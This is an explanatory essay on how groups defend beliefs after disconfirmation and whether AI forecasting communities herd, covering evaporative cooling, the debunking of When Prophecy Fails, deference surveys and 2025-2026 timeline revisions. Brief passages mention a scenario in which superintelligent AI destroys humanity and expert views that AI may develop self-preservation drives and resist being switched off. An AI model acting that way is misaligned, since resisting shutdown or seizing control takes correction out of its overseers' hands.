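When a group suffers an embarrassment, the members with the most doubts leave first, so the group can become more committed on average even if nobody in it becomes more confident. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), by LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares this to cooling a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape.

Suppose a forum has ten members. Four are 90% sure of the group's belief, three are 60% sure and three are 30% sure, for an average of 63%. Evidence against the belief then lowers everyone's confidence by ten percentage points, and the three least confident members, now at 20%, leave. The average among the other seven is 67%, so the forum looks more confident than before even though every member correctly became less confident.

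Yudkowsky also thought the doubters had been restraining everyone else, so the remaining members might become more extreme once the doubters left. *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs*, a later LessWrong post, applied the idea to a polygamist offshoot of the Mormon church. A commenter on the post pointed out that the political theorist Russell Hardin had proposed the same mechanism earlier.

Third Bit's *Changing Minds* (2026) offers an explanation for why doubters leave instead of staying to argue. It draws on research into contested political and social issues, where beliefs often show who belongs to a group, so a person who changes her mind can lose the group too. A holder who had made friends on the voice calls would lose them as well as her money.

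Evaporative cooling is a simple and plausible hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. StockTwits users became less likely to keep following other bulls after a share fell, which fits the idea that disappointed people leave. Nobody measured whether the remaining bulls were surer as a result. To test that, researchers would need to measure the confidence of every member, including those who left, before and after the bad news.

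### Downvotes and deletions

Groups can also drive doubters out. Reddit's moderators can delete a post or ban its author, and ordinary members can downvote a comment until few people see it. In the Reddit voting experiment, a single planted downvote lowered a comment's final score, and downvotes from many members who dislike the same opinion could presumably lower it much further.

Anson Au, a sociologist and long-time member of r/wallstreetbets, argued in *WallStreetBets and GameStop saga reveals the cultural power of social media* that during the squeeze, members eventually tuned out dissenting opinions and backed popular ones because they wanted acceptance. This is one member's informed opinion. Good counts of how much dissent moderators removed from the GameStop forums are hard to find, partly because a deleted post leaves at most a placeholder. Some critics gathered on their own forum,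 r/gme_meltdown, where the holders did not have to answer them.

Moderators do have good reasons to remove some posts, since a forum that never deleted insults, spam or constantly repeated objections would lose members too. From outside, it's hard to tell whether a forum shows little disagreement because its moderators remove such posts or because its dissenters have given up.

### Did a doomsday group really grow stronger?

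Yudkowsky treated it as established that groups often come back stronger after a shock. The best-known source for this claim is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first.

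In the book's account, no saucer came, and early that morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members kept their faith, and those who had avoided reporters now telephoned them. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by explaining the failure away, and recruiting other believers makes the explanation easier to accept.

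*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) draws on Festinger's papers, which later became available to researchers, to argue that the book's central claims are false and that Festinger and his co-authors knew it. According to the book, no editor published the first letter that Charles Laughead, Martin's chief follower, sent out about the flood. Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*, with a sequel in October. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken, one of the co-authors, noted "a great deal of proselytizing". In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a burial plot. The book treats this as a period of little recruiting, but presents a similar talk with an air force sergeant on 18 December as a sign of new zeal.

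The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin's followers believed that Riecken had a special spiritual role, and he encouraged this belief. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and gave a passionate speech about faith. Riecken then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after this. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group's members.

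The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later led a new group of followers under another name, and the 24 volumes of her teachings contain no defense of the prophecy or the message that replaced it.

Later researchers who watched other groups through failed prophecies mostly saw no burst of recruiting either. They disagree more about whether such groups survive. The religious scholar J. Gordon Melton argued in 1985 that a failed prophecy tends to strengthen a group. Kelly replies that two of Melton's five examples fell apart immediately, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly adds that the literature suffers from survivorship bias, since surviving sects are easier to study than vanished ones. He concludes that collapse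 is the most common outcome, though groups do better if their prophecy came from a widely accepted authority such as the Bible than if it came from one person's visions.

Part of Festinger's account still holds. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly thinks this is beside the point, because Festinger's claim was about the prophecy. Both can be right, since the leaders gave up a dated prediction but kept the outlook that had produced it. In her remark to the magazine, Martin also reinterpreted the prediction more than she admitted error, and Laughead suggested at the time that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". On the night itself he said "I can't afford to doubt", which is close to what the theory predicts, even if Riecken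 provoked the speech.

Cognitive dissonance theory does not depend on this one group, but a replication has also cast doubt on one of its standard laboratory tests. In that test, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that their opinion will move further towards the essay if they felt free to refuse. *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the freedom to refuse made no detectable difference across many laboratories. People who wrote such essays did still shift towards them compared with people who wrote about something neutral.

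Even if doomsday groups usually collapse, the number of Bed Bath & Beyond shareholders may help explain why some carried on. If one believer in a hundred stays after a failure, a group of 30 will probably have nobody left, but a crowd of 50,000 shareholders would still have 500, who could find each other online. The 250 people who met in Florida may therefore be those who remained after nearly everyone else had given up.

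### Do people in AI debates use the same defences?

Enthusiasts, people worried about AI, and sceptics all have beliefs that events can contradict. The examples that follow illustrate how they can defend those beliefs, but don't show how often each group does so.

Name-calling comes closest to what Nguyen describes. An enthusiast can dismiss a safety researcher as a "doomer", and a worrier or sceptic can dismiss an engineer at an AI company as a "shill". All sides use "grifter" for anyone who earns money from the opposite opinion. Each label gives listeners a reason to ignore whatever that person says next. Such insults may also unite the target's own side, as Citron Research's may have done on r/wallstreetbets.

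Pointing out an interest is still fair. An employee with shares in an AI company gains when people believe in its products, and an author with a book about AI catastrophe gains when people are afraid, so there is reason to check their claims more carefully. An accusation of bias is more suspect when the accuser never applies it to allies with the same interest, or uses it instead of answering the claim.

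People may dismiss a test of AI once a program passes it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, and it could do nothing else. People were right to conclude that chess had been a poor test, because they had learned that playing it well doesn't require general intelligence. Similarly, a critic may have good reason to discount a benchmark if a model saw the answers during training, or if models with high scores fail at the work the benchmark was supposed to represent.

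A claim that a test is flawed is less convincing if somebody makes it only after an AI passes, and then does the same with later tests. Fans do this as well as sceptics. A fan of one company may cite a benchmark while that company leads it, then call it meaningless when a rival takes the lead. A critic who doesn't want to be suspected of making excuses can say in advance what result would change her mind.

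People who predict a disaster that does not happen can also say that their warnings prevented it, as Martin's group believed about the flood. This is sometimes true. The New Year of 2000 passed quietly partly because programmers had spent years repairing software, and they could point to the repairs. Someone who says that public concern made a dangerous AI model safe should likewise be able to name what the company changed.

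The evidence most often turns against a belief when a predicted date passes, and defenders usually say the prediction was right but early. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

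The more firmly a forecaster predicted a date, the more a miss should lower their confidence in the theory behind it. Suppose Maya is 60% sure that AI progress is fast and 40% sure that it is slow. She thinks a certain milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by December if progress is fast, and a 10% chance if it is slow. If December passes without it, her confidence that progress is fast should fall from 60% to 25%. If she says "just a slight delay" and stays at 60%, she is ignoring the evidence.

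If Maya's theory that progress is fast had given the milestone only a 40% chance of arriving by December, the same miss would lower her confidence in the theory from 60% to 50%. She could then fairly say "it may just be late," because she had allowed for lateness from the start. It therefore helps to write down the whole range of dates beforehand, not only the most likely one. Missing a new date should also count in full. If Maya in the first example moves the milestone back a year, gives it the same chances as before, and it fails to arrive again, she should be only about 7% sure that progress is fast.

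## Do online AI communities herd?

People who argue about AI often accuse each other of herding. Some critics say that people who expect powerful AI soon got the idea from one another, and some who expect it say that those who dismiss it got their view the same way. Researchers have hardly tested either claim directly, so the evidence comes from small surveys, descriptions of particular communities and studies designed to measure something else.

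### What would count as evidence?

Herding in an online AI community should have observable effects. Members' views might be more alike than the evidence warrants. Friends might agree more than strangers who have the same information. Opinion might shift within weeks without any news, and members might hold a view firmly without being able to give the reasons for it.

All of these can happen without copying. People who read the same strong test results at the same time should end up with similar views. Friends may agree because a shared opinion brought them together, as it did on StockTwits. A forum's mood can change in a week without news because members have just read last month's paper. And many people who cannot explain how vaccines work are right to trust people who understand them.

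Shared news is especially hard to rule out as the cause of agreement. The stock researchers needed users' old posts to separate its effect from that of peers, and nobody seems to have done the same for an AI forum. Several signs of herding together would be more convincing than any one of them. For example, researchers might find that members who had all read the same paper each agreed with their own friends about it and couldn't say why.

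The easiest sign of herding to measure is how close people's views are. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in their answers to the uncertainty each expert expressed and about half to disagreement between experts. The panel had clearly not settled on one view, though smaller groups within it could have. These experts were answering a survey, so the result does not show how much people on a forum disagree.

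### Whom do forum members follow?

When three people repeat Ann's forecast of 2030 without saying it is hers, one opinion looks like four. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that something similar was happening on the EA Forum and LessWrong. Members seemed to treat one another's timelines as independent, though most of what they knew might have come from the same ten or so people. Clarke worried that they would become overconfident and think the question was nearly settled, and that people who talked to each other a lot would converge for no good reason.

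In October 2022, Clarke and McCaffary asked 91 users of the two forums whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines (*Deference on AI timelines*, 2023). The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views relied on similar assumptions, so three of the five most-named people were not fully independent of one another.

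This survey is the most direct measurement of deference in an AI community, and it partly supports Clarke's suspicion. A few people had a lot of influence, but many respondents said they relied mainly on their own judgement. They may have overstated their independence. One commenter suggested that the results showed whom people claim to defer to, since it is uncomfortable to admit that you have no view of your own. Another user thought they might have answered "inside view", the forums' term for an independent impression, when much of their view had come from spending time around people who held it. Some of the less popular people on the list may also have been deferring to the more popular ones. All three problems would make the survey understate copying.

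The survey was also open to anyone, so its 91 respondents may not be typical. It did not measure how much weight they gave to each person. It took place just before the release of ChatGPT, so the list of influential people has probably changed.

### Colleagues, friends and funders

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how a community of people worried about advanced AI formed and lasted. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that the same activities recruit members and produce the community's knowledge. They give the example of an imaginary student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her free time on safety papers posted there. By then the community has supplied her reading, her career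 plan and probably many of the friends who might have disagreed with her.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the AI safety field soon after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had committed large sums to the field in 2022. Their study shows how agreement could follow social ties, but does not measure whether it did. Medicine also recruits students, gives them textbooks and introduces them to future colleagues. The researchers deliberately excluded other groups of AI researchers and activists, so they could not say whether the safety community was unusual.

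Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving also provides most of Transformer's own funding, as the article discloses. A small circle of like-minded donors funds many of the training programmes that bring people into the field. Many researchers in the San Francisco area have friends, partners and former colleagues at the companies whose systems they study. The article warns that people there may mistake groupthink for truth.

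Its most concrete example is the many newcomers who have taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers by examining its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and to grantmakers who shared their views. Funding can plausibly steer what people work on, but its effect on what they believe is harder to show, because grantmakers also choose people who already agree with them. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see whether their views later diverged.

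In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship, one kind of social tie, in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as discrimination, while AI safety researchers focus more on the dangers of very capable systems. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Among safety researchers, 74% of collaborations were with other safety researchers, and among ethics researchers, 68% were with other ethics researchers.

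These figures probably overstate the divide. Roytburg and Miller classed authors by the keywords in their papers. Co-authors share a paper's keywords, so writing together tends to put them in the same group. The statistical checks compared the results with random labels and random links, neither of which reproduces this effect. About half of the 4,564 authors they analysed had also published on both sides, and people who work on the same topic may disagree about it.

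If members of a community rarely check one another's results, a single mistaken paper can mislead many of them. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) read ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, but a new paper can seldom cite a replication, because replications come later. Nine discussed their own limitations. The sample was tiny, and Navaie coded it alone. A larger study is under way.

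### What do AI experts believe, and what have they heard of?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for patterns in the opinions of AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

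The answers formed two clusters. In the first, people tended to think that AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. In the second, people expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" perspectives.

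These clusters are weak evidence of herding. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at a correlation of 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The beliefs also support one another. Someone who thinks that an AI system will have no goals has good reason to think that it won't resist being switched off, and a careful person working alone could easily arrive at either cluster. A correlation between people's views on the off switch and their views on something unrelated, such as nuclear power, would be stronger evidence of herding.

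Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of it. But a table in the paper shows that 63% had at most heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it. The two figures contradict each other, though most respondents evidently knew next to nothing about the idea. In the same table, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, and 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem.

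The people least worried about AI were also the least familiar with these ideas. Some of them may therefore have rejected a view without knowing the main arguments for it, which would suggest deference among sceptics. But safety researchers coined or popularised much of this vocabulary, so knowing it partly reflects contact with them. Someone can also think of an argument without knowing its name, or learn the name without understanding the argument. The correlation could arise because good arguments persuade people who hear them, because newcomers to the safety community pick up its worries along with its vocabulary, or because people who are already worried read more about the subject. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

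The safety researchers appear much more united than everyone else, but the group was probably small, and most of its members in the sample came through one fellowship in Cambridge. On the statement that people can always turn off badly behaved AI systems, they averaged 1.29, close to the strongest possible disagreement, while academics averaged 2.93. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are whole numbers of sevenths (1.29 is nine sevenths), so probably only seven of them answered. They may have influenced one another, or the fellowship may have attracted people who already agreed.

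### Do the two sides have reasons?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first version December 2025) studied the arguments that prominent people make about AI in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, which is popular with people in technology. It used several language models together to extract 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, and to label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. The models then compared optimists' and pessimists' arguments to find where they contradicted each other. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for thirty of the speakers.

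The researchers compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about whether AI could destroy humanity and judged that 82% contradicted each other. The figure was 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. The disputes about extinction were mostly about forecasts and causal claims. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

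The two camps rarely disagreed about current facts, as they often would if they heard different news. This suggests that at least the leading figures on each side do not live in separate information bubbles. They also gave reasons for their conclusions, typically five premises for each. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, averaging 5.9 against 5.5.

In 76% of cases, though, the language models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left out, assuming that the argument was meant to hold together. This could make some arguments look more complete than they were. Guests on a long interview show are also unusually good at explaining their opinions, and their followers may be much worse at it. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their views and did not study who had influenced whom.

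The findings do suggest why people are tempted to defer. A listener cannot settle whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right by looking up what today's systems can do. She has to judge a forecast and a chain of causes, and many people will pick the speaker they trust more.

### The quarrel over short timelines

Short timelines are forecasts that very capable AI will arrive within a few years. Some members of LessWrong and the EA Forum think these forecasts have spread through their communities mainly by deference. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) accepts that people have to defer on most questions, because there are too many to study properly. But it warns that deference causes information cascades, leads people to make the same mistakes at the same time, and makes questions seem settled when they aren't.

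Critics also argue that funding encourages herding. One LessWrong user recalled asking more than five people connected with funders in these communities about research into enhancing human intelligence, and all of them said it didn't matter because timelines were short. This is one person's memory of a few conversations, and the funders may have had good reasons. If the story is typical, though, applicants have a strong incentive to accept short timelines, or at least to write proposals that assume them.

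Another critic thinks EA Forum members' high opinion of the community's reasoning is part of the problem. In this critic's view, members assume that the community would already have noticed any obvious hole in an argument, so they conclude that an outsider who points one out is probably mistaken. Shi and DiFranzo suggested that readers of popular Reddit threads make a similar assumption when they don't ask for evidence. Nobody has tested whether EA Forum members reason this way.

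Defenders reply that members of these communities do more than copy one another. They argue publicly and at length, state probabilities, and publish models so that others can see and change the assumptions. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines* (2026), for instance, one participant gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The participant added that deferring to other experts would not lengthen these timelines by much. In the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), one participant complained that forecasts invite people to quibble with them instead of facing the evidence, but even quibbling shows that people are not simply copying the forecast.

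Sceptics take part in these arguments too. When a member posted *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* to the EA Forum, a commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against predictions that AGI will arrive soon. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can.

Deference may make timelines longer rather than shorter. In an older LessWrong exchange, one participant argued that cascades had made timelines too long. This participant had polled readers and found that their independent impressions gave notably earlier dates than the views they held after allowing for other people's. The poll was informal and its respondents were reading a post about fast progress, but it is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of belief in an AI community. The participant also thought that people with very short timelines often kept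 quiet, partly because outsiders would think them crazy.

The same exchange supports both sides, because a community can disagree widely within a range of views while seldom debating the limits of that range. This participant considered any central estimate from two to forty years reasonable, but called people who expected AI to take more than fifty years "pretty silly". The other person replied that the most thorough investigation they knew of gave a 35% chance of fifty years or more.

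Arguing in the open is the best of these defences, because people in the cascade models don't share their reasons. But a forum where most members lean one way will still produce more arguments for that side. Bets penalise false confidence, but they work badly for the most extreme forecasts, because someone who expects humanity to be extinct in ten years has no use for winnings paid after that. Published models are useful to people who inspect them, but add little if most readers only repeat the predicted date.

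A new survey could settle some of this by asking a random sample of members for their independent impression, their final view, their reasons, and whose opinions they had read first. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from 2023 and 2024, the interviewer asked people in the field to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others, but did not also ask what they would believe after deferring.

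### What about sceptics and accelerationists?

Accelerationists want AI development to go faster, and sceptics doubt that current methods will lead to very powerful AI, or that the dangers are as great as others say. No study appears to have measured deference in either group, or tested whether their views shift without news or whether ordinary members can explain them. Much more has been written about herding among people who worry about AI, partly because they discuss their own possible biases in public, but this doesn't mean that they herd more.

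*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) comes closest to addressing this question for accelerationists. Using statements by technology leaders, the paper argues that the promise of AGI keeps attracting money because it is vague and lies far in the future, so nobody can show that it has failed. The vagueness also lets very different investors commit to the same vision. The paper offers a theory about the people who make these promises, whom the author openly criticizes, and has no data on whether or why followers believe the promises. The point about vagueness applies equally to undated warnings of catastrophe and to sceptics' claims that AI will "never" truly understand anything.

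Accelerationists have obvious reasons to agree with one another. Many are founders, investors or employees who gain if others share their optimism, and the same investors often back several of their companies. It is uncertain whether these incentives have changed their beliefs, and equally uncertain whether donors have changed the beliefs of safety researchers.

Sceptics face a different kind of social pressure. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed work on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, compared their reaction to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young researcher in such a department might have avoided the subject without examining the arguments. Field's least concerned respondents, who were also the least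 familiar with the arguments, may include people like this. But academics may also have read early work on the subject and found it unconvincing. Safety research has since become fashionable in the same departments, probably both because the systems improved and because respected colleagues took it up.

### How forum users corrected a report

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its expert panel. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" AI progress scenario, in which AI could write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks. Yarrow Bouchard, an EA Forum user who doubts that AGI is near, looked up the question in the report and found that the experts had been asked something else.

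The institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best match for the progress they had seen. An answer of 23% is therefore a predicted share of votes. Bouchard compared it to an election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote, which does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a later account by another forum user, showed that the two numbers can be quite different even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to say so anyway. Her best prediction of the vote share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Someone who thought rapid progress much likelier, but trusted the panel less, could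 give the same answer. The answer alone does not reveal what either of them believes about AI.

Bouchard had raised three objections. The first was that the report sometimes left out the words "best matching", and one of its authors quickly agreed to restore them. The second was that the report confused votes with probabilities. The author initially defended the wording because asking people to predict a group's later judgement is an established way to score forecasts that have no objective answer. Bouchard explained the problem several times without success, then handed the argument over to titotal, who seemed more likely to persuade because of their reputation and mathematical knowledge. By 2 December, less than three weeks after the first post, the institute had corrected the report and its own forum announcement. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose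 "rapid".

The third objection was that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher, and that this might have pulled people's answers upwards. The author mostly stood by the question on this point.

The correction fixed the wording but not the data. One of the panel's superforecasters said on the forum that he had misread the question, and titotal thought others probably had too, so nobody can be sure how respondents understood the question that produced the 23% figure. The institute replied that the mistake had no large effect on its main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, since this was one question out of 18, but thought the question was among the most important because it came closest to asking whether AI would soon transform the world.

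This is good evidence that an online AI community can correct a mistake in work that many of its members respect. Bouchard argued against the prevailing view on the forum, the report's authors answered in public, and titotal and at least one other reader changed their minds. It also shows the pressures on a dissenter, because that other reader had to ask people not to downvote Yarrow's post for being abrasive and going against the consensus. The decisive argument succeeded only after someone with more standing took it up, so deference helped to correct the mistake.

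The mistake was also unusually easy to prove. The claim and the question were in the same document, so anyone who doubted Bouchard could compare them in a few minutes. A member who thinks the whole forum is wrong about when AGI will arrive has no document that would prove it.

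## Why did forecasts of advanced AI swing back and forth in 2025 and 2026?

Between April 2025 and November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI later and then moved them earlier again. They may have been copying one another's moods, or the evidence may have changed direction.

The clearest record of these swings comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, both at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. On 3 April 2025 they and three co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a widely read scenario of how AI systems might take over programming and then AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI destroys humanity.

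In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland collected the dates he and Kokotajlo had given over the years. The table shows the date by which each thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, where AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies a change of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026.

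| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Forecasts moved much further in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the author. All of them thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They meant roughly that a company would rather have AI do all its research than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

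The swings of 2025 were small compared with earlier ones. In 2018, by Lifland's rough reconstruction, Kokotajlo expected advanced AI around 2070. By November 2020 his forecast had moved to 2030, and for the next five years it stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. Lifland's forecast moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 at the end of 2024.

### The most likely year and the median

Part of the swing that newspaper readers saw came from people summarising forecasts in different ways. A forecast of a date is a list of probabilities for different years. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

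Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 7% in 2030, and smaller chances in every later year. Her single most likely year, the mode, is 2027, but the chances don't add up to 50% until 2030. She could write a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 and still expect it to come later.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note to the AI 2027 scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Two months later, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of doom. The Irish Examiner ran a version of the Guardian's story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

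The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with a newer figure that was not a mode. The papers had also treated the default settings on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, when they were Lifland's. Comparing 2027 with Lifland's January 2026 median suggests a delay of eight years, but Lifland's forecast had moved by about three and a half years and Kokotajlo's by about two and a half.

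The newspapers were right that the dates had moved later, and The Independent quoted Kokotajlo saying that his own forecast had been later than 2027 from the start. The project's staff accepted some blame for not prominently publishing their old medians or new mode. In the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they said they had written to every publication and received only one reply, which denied any error.

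### The drift to later dates

In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 and gave two reasons. The first was a set of corrections to the mathematical model behind the scenario. A month earlier, titotal, the forum user who later helped to correct the expert survey, had published a long criticism of the model. The second was a trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers in the trial took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they had expected the tools to save them time.

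OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. The launch presentation included charts with bars of the wrong height, the system that chose between faster and slower models malfunctioned on the first day, and users demanded the return of an older model. Many commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling.

METR's measurements did not show a stall. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task, measured in human working time, the model can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on or slightly above the trend. People who had expected an ordinary step forward had little reason to change their forecasts, but those who had thought a sudden leap likely that year had reason to, because it had not come.

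Kokotajlo gave his new date, the end of 2029, the day after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He recommended Greenblatt's written analysis but said his own numbers were somewhat different. This was probably a peer effect, but it was not herding if Greenblatt persuaded him with reasons. The wider gloom about GPT-5 spread over a few days on X and Reddit, where people can easily copy each other's opinions, but no study seems to have separated copying from people's own disappointment with the product.

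The last part of the drift came from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Lifland's 2035 forecast came from this model's early results.

Lifland has been unusually open about his peers' influence. In mid-2024 he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, which he attributed at least partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". In 2021 he had discounted such people's views because he thought those who worry about AI tend to be people who expect it soon. He also wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he changed his mind on some occasions. Forecasters' own explanations are still the best evidence available, but they may understate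 peer influence because people can find it easier to remember a benchmark score than a friend's opinion.

### The return to earlier dates

Evidence of faster progress was already appearing while the press was reporting later forecast dates. Within a week in November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI released a new coding model and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, about twice GPT-5's. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to AI agents in December.

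AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward two forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI coding tools. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both mainly cited METR's measurements of newer models. Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and Lifland estimated every 4.5.

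A modest change in the measured doubling time for AI task length can move a forecast by more than a year, even if forecasters don't copy one another. Suppose AI can reliably do one-hour tasks, and automating all coding requires it to do a year's work, about 2,000 hours. That is 11 doublings, which would take about five years at 5.5 months each but less than four at 4 months each. The AI Futures Model is more complicated, but it is sensitive to the doubling time for the same reason.

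Other inputs depended more on judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that AI would have to handle tasks that take a person three working years before it could automate coding. He reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple calculation, that would bring the forecast forward by about six months, or 1.6 doublings in task length. The group also deferred slightly, and openly, to some respected researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner than it did.

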